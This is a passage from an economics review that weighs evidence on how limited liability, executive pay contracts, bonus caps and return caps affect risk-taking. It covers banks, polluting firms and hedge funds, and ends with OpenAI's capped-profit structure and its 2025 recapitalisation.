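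Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability during widespread distress. In his data for 1892 to 1930, states with single liability (ordinary limited liability) had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during banking crises, especially in 1930. Double liability may stop preventing failures when many banks are in trouble at once, or the crises may have hit the double-liability states harder.

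To deal with that second possibility, Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. They matched six single-liability states to six neighbours with double liability. Each pair lay in the same Federal Reserve district and had similar failure rates among national banks, whose shareholders had double liability everywhere. Between 1929 and February 1933, about 37% of the single-liability banks got into trouble, compared with just under 29% of the double-liability banks.

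| Kind of trouble | Difference under single liability | Relative to double liability |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | +8.4 percentage points | +29% |
| Takeover by another bank | +5.9 | +69% |
| Permanent closure | +3.1 | +20% |
| Emergency sale of new shares | +0.7 | +33% |
| Temporary closure | −0.9 | −27% |

Takeovers belong in the table because few were signs of success. In 84% of the takeovers with adequate records, the merged bank had less capital than the two banks had reported before the deal.

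The study isolates incentives unusually well because shareholders paid only after their bank had failed. Their money could not have kept it open, so any benefit must have come from how people behaved beforehand. Bad loans accounted for much more of the extra closures at single-liability banks than heavy withdrawals did, which suggests that depositor runs were not the main cause. The two groups of banks also had similar debts and cash reserves in 1928, so the additional risk probably lay in something depositors could not see, such as loan quality.

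The main weakness of this conclusion is that it rests on only 12 states, which may have differed in ways the matching missed. When Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to adjust for local conditions, the gap grew to 10 points but became less certain (p = 0.105). Controlling for all the other differences in state regulation at once reduced the original gap to 6.3 points. The states had also settled their rules by 1893, so the study compares long-standing laws and does not follow any bank through a change in the rules.

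Lawmakers began to abolish double liability soon after 1933. Many of the shareholders charged under it during the Depression had taken no part in running their banks, and they resented having to pay. Federal deposit insurance also seemed to make their payments unnecessary.

### Bankers who married after the law changed

Any comparison between states can reflect differences other than owners' liability. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) instead compares individual bankers within New England between 1867 and 1880.

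Under the old common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could seize it. New marital property laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. This limited liability for bankers who married after the change, while those who had married earlier still had their wives' property at stake, even if they ran similar banks under the same banking rules.

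Suppose two couples each have $20,000, of which $8,000 came from the wife. Both husbands' banks fail, and each man owes $18,000. The couple who married before the law can lose the whole $18,000 and keep $2,000. The couple who married after it lose only the husband's $12,000, a third less, and keep $8,000.

Koudijs and colleagues studied a law that reduced the liability of bankers who married after it passed. They found that banks run by these bankers borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit their losses. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

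That last result matters because the two groups of bankers could have differed in other ways. Men who married later were probably younger on average, and young bankers might be more reckless or have less experience of a slump. But youth alone would not explain why the effects were larger where the law protected more of the household's wealth. It is harder to rule out that men who married rich women were unusually ambitious, though it seems unlikely that many of them timed their weddings to prepare for a bank failure.

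Even a risk-averse banker may borrow more when his household's wealth is shielded. In earlier work that Aldunate and colleagues cite, Koudijs and his co-authors showed that such a banker values the right to default on depositors because it makes them share his losses. Shielding his household's wealth adds to that protection. The marriage laws changed how much the people who made the loans stood to lose, whereas double liability also fell on shareholders who had no say in the lending, so the marriage-law study is a better guide to founders than to distant investors.

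The delayed losses and fraudulent loans are also a reason to doubt a company's own reports of its condition, since a manager with less to lose may take more risk and be less honest about it.

### Factories and the Bestfoods ruling

People who live above contaminated groundwater are closer than bank depositors to the outsiders in the example.

A 1980 American law, commonly called Superfund, makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Many sites belong to subsidiaries, and limited liability usually protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator and had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In seven of the regional circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. Elsewhere, the parent paid only if it had abused the corporate form, for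 example through fraud.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in 1998, holding in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility. Ordinary oversight, such as appointing a subsidiary's directors or approving its budget, was not enough. The ruling gave more protection to parents with plants in the seven stricter circuits and changed little for plants elsewhere.

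*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares the two groups of plants using data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The comparisons are between plants that had the same parent or emitted the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others.

Akey and Appel found no clear change in the plants' output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The plants cut back on pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15% to 17%, but their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. This fits Shavell's account of how judgment-proof companies choose their level of care.

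The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection from liability was most likely to matter. It also came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose with share-price volatility.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Companies report their own emissions, although an official audit found errors of under 3% in most industries. The ruling may have discouraged regulators from pursuing nearly insolvent subsidiaries, which would have weakened deterrence further. Plants in the stricter circuits had also been doing more to reduce pollution before 1998. Akey and Appel take this as a sign that liability was working, but those plants might have reduced these efforts anyway once they had made the easiest improvements.

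*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a separate comparison of state laws, similarly found that strict liability for polluters reduced the frequency and severity of unintended pollution releases. The result depends on a statistical model in which states may have adopted strict liability in response to the releases.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

Stricter liability can also lead a company to hand its dangerous work to someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that companies have the most reason to do this when the harm is both large and slow to appear. Large damages make evasion worthwhile, and a delay of decades gives owners time to arrange it. A manufacturer that uses a chemical suspected of causing cancer could buy the finished part from a small independent firm. By the time workers fall ill, the small firm may have closed or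 have too little money to pay them.

American courts and lawmakers changed liability rules in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins linked these changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered hazardous industries, and concluded that this kind of divestiture might be a significant problem.

The evidence is indirect, because new companies may enter a hazardous industry even if nobody is trying to avoid lawsuits. Liability may have raised established producers' costs and pushed up prices, which attracts new entrants. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but it does not find that the number of small firms necessarily grew.

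If stricter liability leads large companies to move hazardous work to their suppliers, a study of large companies alone will overstate its benefit. Their safety records will improve while the same accidents happen at the suppliers.

### Firms that discovered a danger they already had

The cases so far involved changes in the law on known dangers. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble*, studied companies that learned of a new danger under existing law. Between 1980 and 2006, scientists identified 121 chemicals as carcinogens, and workers at 2,209 firms had already been exposed to at least one of them. Each discovery had little effect on current profits but added a small chance of enormous claims years later.

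Asbestos led to lawsuits against more than 8,400 companies, bankrupted at least 85 of them and was likely to cost defendants between $200bn and $265bn in total. American workers usually receive compensation through an insurance scheme instead of suing their employer, but they can sue in some cases, such as when the employer knew of the danger and took few precautions.

These companies mostly acted to reduce their risk, although the theory of risk shifting suggests that a company close to bankruptcy will gamble. Within a few years of a discovery, the affected firms had grown about 10% larger on average than similar firms without the exposure. Firms at high risk of bankruptcy grew 38% to 48% more than comparable firms, while those at low risk did not grow.

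They paid for this growth mainly by issuing shares, and at least half of it came from acquisitions. The businesses they bought were often in unrelated industries and produced plenty of cash, which could help pay future claims.

The affected firms paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher than those in other deals, and their share prices did 1.3 points worse when they announced a purchase. Gormley and Matsa think managers were partly protecting their own jobs and wealth. Chief executives who expanded their firms substantially were less likely to lose their jobs later. Firms in which large institutions held many of the shares and managers had weaker defences against a takeover paid more money out to shareholders instead of growing.

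Those payouts show that good corporate governance can leave victims worse off. Suppose the example company, worth $10bn, learns that it has a 1% chance of owing $12bn for harm it has already done.

| Response | Victims collect if the claim arises | Change in owners' average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10bn | none |
| Pay owners $5bn now | $5bn | +$50m |
| Issue $5bn of shares to buy a $5bn business | $12bn | −$20m |

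The payout moves $5bn out of the victims' reach. The purchase lets the company pay them in full and survive with $3bn, so its managers keep their jobs. Shareholders could still prefer the purchase if bankruptcy would be expensive, for instance because customers would leave. But when managers overrule shareholders to protect themselves, people outside the company may benefit.

Of these cases, this is the closest to a newly discovered catastrophic tail risk, but the workers had already been exposed. The study shows how companies prepare for a bill they may have to pay, but not whether they would have taken on the danger in the first place or whether they made their factories safer afterwards.

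### When California limited liability

If limited liability lets shareholders push losses onto others, share prices should rise when the law grants it. Until 1929, shareholders in every California corporation had unlimited liability in proportion to their holdings, much as Hansmann and Kraakman later proposed for damages. The state finished introducing limited liability in 1931. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2003) found no evidence that prices changed as a result. In *Limited Liability in California 1928–31* (2005), Weinstein looked for others who might have benefited and suggested the lawyers.

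One explanation is that unlimited liability rarely cost these shareholders anything. Suppose a company has a 0.1% chance each year of failing with unpaid debts equal to its whole value. At a discount rate of 5%, liability for those debts would lower the share price by about 2%. An effect that small would be hard to detect between 1929 and 1931, when the market could fall by several times as much in a day. Investors may also have expected the change.

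Another explanation is that companies owe most of their debts to lenders and suppliers, whose higher charges would have offset much of the gain. Investors did react to the Bestfoods case, which concerned harm to outsiders. Akey and Appel found that shares in the most exposed parent companies rose by about 1% more than expected around the oral arguments. The California result is therefore weak evidence about damages owed to outsiders. It is better evidence against the fear that unlimited liability must depress share prices, but it cannot show how investors would react to possible claims of $500bn.

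### Losses that no owner could pay

The evidence mostly supports the theory for losses that owners could at least partly cover. Owners and managers with less to lose took more risk or spent less on prevention, at both banks and factories. The clearest estimates are a 29% rise in bank distress and a 5% to 9% rise in toxic releases. These effects are large enough to matter, but far smaller than we would expect from purely self-interested owners with nothing at stake.

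A disaster can cause much more harm than anything in these cases. The $500bn of harm in the example is roughly twice the projected cost of asbestos litigation, which thousands of companies shared. Single companies have been unable to pay even claims in the low billions in full. The US government sought $4.8bn from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6bn from Asarco and $2.1bn from Chemtura for environmental cleanups. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of each claim.

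In theory, even a modest increase in owners' liability should make them somewhat more careful about a $500bn disaster, as the next table shows for the fast plan.

| What owners must pay after a disaster, besides losing the company | Highest chance of disaster they accept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| $10bn | 2.4% |
| $40bn | 1.0% |
| $100bn | 0.5% |
| $500bn | 0.1% |

Double liability corresponds to the second row. It would roughly halve the risk of disaster that owners accept, but they would still choose the fast plan with its 1% risk. They would reject that plan only if they faced a bill of about $40bn, four times the value of their company, and their limit would match society's only if they faced a bill for the whole $500bn. No law in these studies came near full liability in a case where owners could have paid.

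The protective growth that Gormley and Matsa found would probably fade too, because buying a $5bn business that can save a company from a $12bn claim can't save it from a $500bn one. Managers who know that no purchase would preserve their jobs don't have this reason to build up assets that victims could later collect.

It would also be hard to measure the effect of liability on rare disasters with a similar study. A third of the state banks in the Depression sample got into trouble, so a few thousand banks were enough to show a difference. To detect a fall in the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 4,700 independent companies under each liability rule. That is more than the number of banks in either group of the Depression sample, and far more than the number of companies that could do $500bn of harm.

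## Observational studies: pay and fund contracts with options, hurdles and caps

Many people already work under contracts like those in the theory. Bank executives hold options, hedge-fund managers earn fees above a hurdle, and European law has capped bankers' bonuses. The sums at stake are large and researchers can follow these people for years, but nobody assigned the contracts at random.

A bank that grants options may take more risk only because it attracts bolder executives, a problem called selection. A company's risk can also determine how it pays its executives. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, studied American financial firms from 1992 to 2008. Firms whose shares had moved more with the market in earlier years paid their top managers more than firms of similar size and type. A firm one standard deviation riskier by this measure paid 0.27 standard deviations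 more.

Managers at the riskier firms owned about the same fraction of their company as managers elsewhere, so their wealth fluctuated more. Cheng and colleagues argue that the higher pay compensated them for this extra risk. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG all paid highly, so a simple comparison would link high pay to disaster even if the pay had caused none of the risk.

### Bank chief executives in the 2008 crisis

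Many politicians and economists blamed the financial crisis on bankers' pay. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this claim on 95 American banks. It valued each chief executive's shares and options at the end of 2006, then tracked each bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

Banks whose chiefs stood to gain more from volatility did not perform worse. After adjustment for differences such as bank size, banks that paid large cash bonuses did not perform worse either. The worst performers were banks whose chiefs stood to gain or lose the most money from changes in the share price. When that exposure was one standard deviation larger, share returns were 9.6 percentage points lower and return on equity 10.5 points lower.

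The finding about options is weaker evidence than it looks. At the end of 2006 only 12% of the options had an exercise price above the share price, and an option with an exercise price well below the share price behaves much like a share. The median chief executive would have gained about $500,000 from a 1% rise in the share price, but only $53,100 from a 1% rise in its volatility. These executives were mostly large shareholders with a few options added, so the study is a better test of share ownership than of options, and owning shares did not make them careful enough to avoid the crisis.

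Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the bank CEOs took risks that they believed were good for shareholders. Few sold their shares before the crash, and none reported hedging them. Their average loss was $31.5m, but the median was $5.1m.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) dispute the popular belief that the crisis wiped out the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4bn in cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman about $1bn. Because executives keep what they earned in the good years, they can come out ahead even after large losses in a crash. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied 14 of the largest American financial institutions and also concluded that pay had encouraged excessive risk.

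Both sides mainly asked whether executives had served their shareholders. The example company's managers would serve their shareholders by choosing the fast plan, so aligning managers with shareholders does little to protect outsiders.

Other studies have found more risk where pay was more option-like. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) review several in *Deregulating Banker Pay*. In 2013, Robert DeYoung and co-authors linked stronger risk-taking incentives for the chief executives of large American banks to greater risk at those banks. In 2018, Adam Kolasinski and Nan Yang found that firms whose chief executives could cash out their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and a higher chance of financial distress.

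Outside banking, Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend came closer to isolating cause and effect in 2017 by studying companies that fix their option grants several years ahead. The size of these grants can jump when a new plan begins, for reasons unrelated to that year's business. Larger grants led to more volatile share prices, mainly because the companies borrowed more. But a 2012 study by Rachel Hayes and co-authors did not find that companies became less risky when they cut option pay after an accounting change.

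### Pay that resembles debt

When a company promises an executive a pension or deferred salary without setting the money aside, she becomes one of its lenders. She may lose most of the money if the company goes bankrupt, and she gets no more than the promised sum if the company doubles in value.

In 2007 Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack studied the pensions of CEOs at 237 large American companies. CEOs who had a lot of debt-like pay, such as pensions, relative to their shares ran their companies more conservatively. Later studies found that American banks whose CEOs held more debt-like pay in 2006 had a lower risk of default and came through the financial crisis better.

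Selection could explain part of this. Sundaram and Yermack found that pay shifts from shares towards pensions as executives age, and older people may be more cautious whatever their contract. Some executives hold part of their deferred pay in their own company's shares, which makes that part much less like debt.

Even if debt-like pay is as effective as these results suggest, it would need to be very large to stop the manager in the example from taking more risk than society would accept. A manager who has only shares will accept the fast plan if the chance of disaster is below 4.8%. Adding a pension that is worth as much as her shares, and that she would also lose in a disaster, lowers her limit to 2.4%. The pension would have to be worth about 50 times as much as her shares to lower it to society's limit of about 0.1%.

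### Hedge funds and the high-water mark

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools for wealthy people and institutions. The manager usually receives a fixed percentage of the assets plus a share of the profits. Under a high-water mark, the manager earns the profit share only on gains that take the fund above its previous peak. If a fund rises from $100m to $130m and then falls to $90m, the manager earns no profit share until it passes $130m.

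In theory, a manager below such a hurdle has a reason to gamble. Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2000), in *Careers and Survival*, tested this on hedge funds and commodity trading advisors, who mostly trade futures, from 1989 to 1998. Each year they recorded each fund's performance through June and how its volatility changed in the second half.

| Fund's position at the end of June | Cases in which volatility then rose more (or fell less) than at the median fund |
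|---|---|
| Behind the median fund | 52.5% |
| Ahead of the median fund | 47.5% |
| Below its own high-water mark | 51.1% |
| Above its own high-water mark | 49.4% |

The gap between the first two rows is modest but too large to be chance, while the smaller gap between the last two could be chance. Managers apparently responded to their rank among rivals more than to the hurdle in their contracts. Companies in a race may do the same. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that a rival would overtake the company tripled the risk of disaster its owners would tolerate.

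Brown and colleagues think the fear of losing their careers restrained managers whose funds were below their high-water mark. Of 715 managers of offshore funds between 1989 and 1995, 278 disappeared from the records before the final year, and the researchers found only five cases of a manager returning. Hedge funds with more volatile returns were more likely to close, even after adjustment for past performance, and so were younger funds. A gamble might take a fund past its mark, but it could also end the manager's chance of earning more fees. Lenders may also have restrained managers by refusing credit to funds that had done badly.

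The test includes only funds with a complete record for the calendar year. This matters for extreme risks because the test omits a manager who gambled in July and closed his fund in October.

### Steady gains and rare losses

If investors leave volatile funds, managers have a reason to seek strategies whose returns look steady. One is to sell insurance against a stock market crash. The seller collects a premium every month and almost never pays out.

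Mark Mitchell and Todd Pulvino found a similar pattern in merger arbitrage in 2001. A merger arbitrageur buys shares in a company that has received a takeover bid, and profits if the deal goes through. They estimated from 4,750 mergers between 1963 and 1998 that the strategy earned about 4% a year more than its risk seemed to justify. Its returns were unrelated to the market in normal times but fell with it in severe declines, when more deals collapse. In 2004 Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik found the same kind of exposure in many hedge funds that trade shares. They calculated that judging such funds only by the average and variance of their returns could understate the worst losses by up to 54%.

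A profit share rewards a strategy of steady gains and rare, catastrophic losses even when the strategy loses money on average. Suppose a $1bn fund gains 5% in a normal year but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything. Before fees, its investors lose an average of $2.5m a year. A manager who takes 20% of the profits earns an average of $9.5m a year and has a 60% chance of ten good years in a row. A high-water mark does not require him to return earlier fees when the loss comes.

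Most pay studies measure risk by share-price volatility, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this measure may not fully capture a firm's tendency to sell crash insurance. The problem is worse for the fast plan, because until the disaster, a company that followed it would report slightly higher profits than its careful rivals and no unusual swings.

Adding companies to the data helps less than one might expect, because companies often fail together. The 95 banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied all went through the same crisis, so they are closer to one observation of a disaster than to 95. Disasters that cost outsiders many times a company's assets are even rarer, and none of the pay studies covers enough of them to compare one contract with another.

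### The European cap on bankers' bonuses

The closest thing to a large-scale test of a return cap is the European Union's limit on bank bonuses, which took effect in January 2014. It applied to employees whose decisions could substantially change their bank's risk, including senior managers and some traders. Their bonuses could be no larger than their fixed pay, or twice as large if shareholders agreed.

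The comparison with OpenAI's former cap is imperfect, because that cap limited the total its investors could take out, while the bonus limit was a ratio of bonus to salary. A bank that had paid $1m in salary and up to $3m in bonus could keep the same $4m maximum by paying $2m in salary and up to $2m in bonus. Banks also had to pay at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments, which could keep rising in value after the award.

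Banks raised fixed pay. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) compares executives whose pay had to change under the rule with those whose pay already complied. It covers 130 board members at 45 large institutions in the three years before and after the decision. More of the affected executives left, but those who left were mainly chief executives of poorly performing banks, so the exodus the industry had predicted did not happen.

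The researchers found no reduction in risk-taking, although they call this evidence "only suggestive". Their 2018 draft, *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, had reported more risk at the banks whose directors were most affected. In *Study on Europe's top bankers*, Koetter compares fixed pay to insurance, because bankers receive it however badly they perform. He wants the cap abolished.

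Koetter's argument is stronger for ordinary losses than for ruin. A banker with a salary of $2m instead of $1m has less to fear from a bad year, but he loses more if the bank collapses and he loses his job. The higher salary could therefore make him less careful about everyday lending but more careful to keep the bank from failing. The study can't separate these two effects.

The cap may also have appeared to do nothing for the simpler reason that it mainly constrained bonuses in Britain. De Angelis and colleagues collected pay data and found that bonuses at EU banks outside Britain already averaged well under 100% of fixed pay before 2014. In Britain, they averaged about 200% for senior managers in 2011 and 260% for other risk-takers.

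An earlier, separate reform, the 2010 Remuneration Code, made British banks delay part of each bonus for at least three years but did not cap bonuses. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that measures of the risk companies posed to the financial system rose in Britain after 2010, but by less at banks than at other companies. British banks also had more chief executives leave without being forced out. De Angelis and colleagues point out that the relative reduction in risk disappears when British banks are compared with European or American banks, which makes it less convincing.

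Britain's removal of the cap provides a better test. The government announced the plan in September 2022, and regulators ended the cap on October 31, 2023. Using data from 2021 to 2025, De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with EU banks, which remained under the cap.

| | Change at British banks relative to EU banks |
|---|---|
| Top managers' variable pay | +32% |
| Top managers' fixed pay | −15% |
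| Top managers' total pay | +19% |
| Sensitivity of share price to the whole market | +15% to +22% |
| Return on equity | −2.6 percentage points |
| Cost of insuring the bank's debt against default | No clear change |
| Average loss on the worst 5% of trading days | No clear change |

British banks also borrowed more relative to their capital. Removing the cap therefore seems to have increased one kind of risk, the kind that moves with the whole market. This fits Carpenter's theory of risk-averse managers, because a manager can offset market risk in her own portfolio but can't easily offset risks specific to her bank. Shareholders did not gain, and De Angelis and colleagues suspect the banks spent the benefit on competing for staff.

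The results on share prices come from only six British banks. The first announcement was also part of Liz Truss's "mini-budget", which threw British markets into turmoil. De Angelis and colleagues argue that the turmoil was too brief to explain changes that lasted for years.

Their finding on extreme losses gives little reassurance about catastrophes, because it concerns the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year, rather than a disaster that happens once in a century. Bank failures would not have revealed much either, because the pay data cover only eight British banking groups, or about 17 bank-years between the end of the cap and the end of 2025. If ending the cap had doubled each group's annual chance of collapse from 1% to 2%, and the groups' risks were independent, there would still have been a 70% chance of seeing no collapse.

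The price of insuring a bank's debt is more informative because it can rise before anything goes wrong. It showed no lasting change, although prices for terms of up to five years began to drift upwards in 2025. But this insurance covers only lenders' losses, so its price leaves out harm to everyone else. Investors will also pay less for the insurance if they expect the government to rescue the bank.

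After the repeal of the bonus cap, the ratio of variable to fixed pay for top managers rose nearly twice as much at the British banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 as at the others, so almost ten years under the cap had not changed how those banks wanted to pay their top managers.

### Savings banks with and without shareholders

In the 1980s many American savings banks were mutuals, which belong to their depositors. The depositors hold both the fixed claim and the residual claim, so they can't profit by shifting risk from one to the other. In the earlier example of a company that owes $4bn, a gamble brought the shareholders $1bn on average and cost the lenders $2bn. Someone who held both claims would lose $1bn on average, so they would refuse the gamble.

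*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned savings banks than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. When mutuals converted to shareholder ownership, they put more money into risky assets and their profits became more variable. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) followed two savings banks that had been similar before 1983. One converted, adopted a riskier financial strategy only after that, and eventually failed, but its controlling shareholders still received substantial payouts.

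Managers choose whether to convert a mutual to stock ownership, so some may have converted because they already planned to take more risk. Jahera (2006) compared savings institutions before and after conversion and found no significant changes in their finances. The 1980s were also unusual because many savings banks were close to insolvency and federal deposit insurance gave most depositors little reason to stop a bank from gambling. The mutuals may therefore have been cautious because their managers owned no shares and would have gained little if a gamble succeeded.

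Combining the two claims would not stop the fast plan, because lenders and shareholders as a group gain from it.

### Companies close to bankruptcy

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that oil and gas companies reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress. Risk-shifting theory predicts the opposite, that shareholders will gamble most when their company is nearly insolvent. Oil and gas companies report spending on exploratory wells, which often find nothing, separately from spending on proven fields. Gilje examined how this spending responded to changes in debt burdens that the companies had not chosen.

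The reduction was greatest at companies with short-term debt, bank loans or strict covenants. A company that must soon renew its loans, or that could breach a covenant, has to keep its lenders satisfied. Shareholders of companies near bankruptcy may therefore have been unable to gamble, so the result does not show that they dislike gambling.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) supports this reading with a study of American industrial companies hit by hurricanes. Moderately distressed companies responded by investing in riskier, less valuable lines of business. The most distressed ones did not, because they had broken their loan covenants and their creditors had taken more control.

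Start-ups funded by selling shares may have no lender with this much power, and even a lender that has it may not intervene. In 2018 Matthew Denes studied venture capital funds that had borrowed with government support. He found that distressed companies in the funds' portfolios took more risk, according to Chen and Duchin.

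## Two AI companies: how OpenAI and Anthropic divided returns and control

Banks, hedge funds and oil companies mostly use contracts similar to their rivals'. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic wrote unusual ones, partly because their founders feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their histories show which terms investors accepted and how long those terms lasted. They cannot show whether the terms made a disaster less likely, because neither company has caused one and there is no otherwise identical company, such as an OpenAI without a return cap, for comparison.

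### The 2019 cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff.

OpenAI (2019) called the new subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Employees' returns were also capped. Returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on payouts or on other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

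OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected caps to fall in later rounds. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). Weiss cites press rumours that returns on Microsoft's $1bn investment in 2019 were capped at 20 times the amount invested. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors.

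In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI presented the cap as a way to share the gains, so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. A later version of its website, which Weiss quotes, added that the cap would encourage investors and employees to balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability" instead of simply maximising profit.

If OpenAI became enormously valuable, even a 100-fold cap would send most of the money to the nonprofit. But a cap that high might not reduce investors' appetite for risk. An investor whose stake had grown only tenfold would still be far below the cap and have the same appetite for risk as an ordinary shareholder.

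In 2023 The Economist and The Information reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not announced. At that rate, a 100-fold cap becomes a 249-fold cap after five years and a 619-fold cap after ten. The $5bn cap on the example company's investors would reach $10.4bn after four years. If the company were still worth $10bn, these investors would then prefer the fast plan, as they do whenever their cap exceeds about $10.1bn. A rising cap also gives investors who have reached it a reason to want growth, because their claim can keep growing only if the company's value does.

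### The order of payment

After Microsoft invested, claims on OpenAI's profits were to be paid in a set order. The table combines press reporting with *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a summary by the research firm Sacra. OpenAI published only the cap on first-round investors' returns and the nonprofit's right to the excess.

| Order of payment (press reporting) | Reported limit |
|---|---|
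| 1. First investors and employees | 100 times the investment |
| 2. Microsoft | Rumoured to be 20 times its 2019 investment |
| 3. The nonprofit | None |

In a queue like this, the party with the most to gain from a gamble changes as the company grows. Suppose the example company pays its first investors up to $2bn, then a large partner up to $6bn, and a nonprofit the rest. The next table shows the highest chance of disaster each would accept for a plan that adds 5% to the company's value if it succeeds.

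| Claim | Company worth $6bn | Company worth $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| First $2bn | 0% | 0% |
| Next $6bn | 7.0% | 0% |
| Everything after that | No financial interest | 20% |

When the company is worth $6bn, the partner receives the whole gain from success and is keener on the gamble than an ordinary shareholder would be. At $10bn, the partner has reached its limit and wants safety, and the nonprofit now has the most to gain.

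OpenAI's real investors are hard to place in this queue because most of their caps were private. If the company was worth $3bn when the first investors bought in, they would have reached 100 times their money at a value of $300bn, or at a higher value if new share issues had diluted them. By October 2025 the company was worth about $500bn, so they may have been close to their cap or past it.

Microsoft's stake was worth about $135bn, roughly ten times the $13bn it had reportedly committed by early 2024. If a 20-fold cap had applied to the whole $13bn, Microsoft would have been about halfway to the cap.

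The most recent investors were much further from reaching a cap on their returns. They bought in during the $6.6bn funding round of late 2024 at a valuation of $157bn, so even a nine-fold cap would not have affected them until OpenAI was worth about $1.4 trillion.

The nonprofit both held the residual claim and controlled the company, so outsiders depended on its directors' sense of duty, as they did with the charity in the earlier example.

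### Why the cap ended

Weiss doubts some critics' claim that the cap was too high to matter, because investors reportedly pressed OpenAI to remove it. He cites a Reuters report that the 2024 funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed replacing the nonprofit's complete control with a significant shareholding.

In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including three Nobel laureates, sent an open letter called *Not for Private Gain* to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. By Weiss's account, they asked the officials to stop the change because it would remove "most, if not all, of the governance safeguards" that OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose. They listed the cap and the nonprofit's control among those safeguards. A follow-up letter in May emphasized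 the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors and executives.

The case for keeping the cap is strongest if OpenAI becomes enormously successful. Suppose the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. The table compares what the nonprofit would get as residual claimant with what it would get from the 26% of ordinary shares it eventually accepted.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit behind $1tn of caps | Nonprofit with 26% of the shares |
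|---|---|---|
| $0.5tn | $0 | $0.13tn |
| $1tn | $0 | $0.26tn |
| $2tn | $1tn | $0.52tn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $2.6tn |

With these caps, the nonprofit does better with shares if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it is worth more. The real total of the caps may have been quite different, but the pattern would be the same. The exchange gave the nonprofit more money in ordinary outcomes and less in the extreme ones that OpenAI's founders had in mind when they designed the cap.

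The letter's case for the cap as a safety measure is weaker than its case for the nonprofit's control. Many investors were probably too far below their caps to be restrained by them, and those at their caps had no control. OpenAI yielded to the demand for nonprofit control when it revised its plan in May 2025.

### Ordinary shares and a warrant

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on October 28, 2025, changing the kinds of claims on the company and who holds them. This ended the cap on investors' returns, which had lasted six years and seven months. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold the same ordinary stock. The Foundation received 26%, worth about $130bn, and Microsoft roughly 27%. Other investors and current and former employees hold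 the remaining 47%.

In the example, this change gives all three parties the same appetite for risk. Under the earlier queue, with the company valued at $10bn, the first two claimants would accept no chance of disaster and the nonprofit would accept up to 20%. If all three exchange their claims for ordinary shares, each will accept up to 4.8%. Investors who had a reason to oppose the fast plan now have a reason to support it, and the nonprofit, which controls the company, has less reason to take risks.

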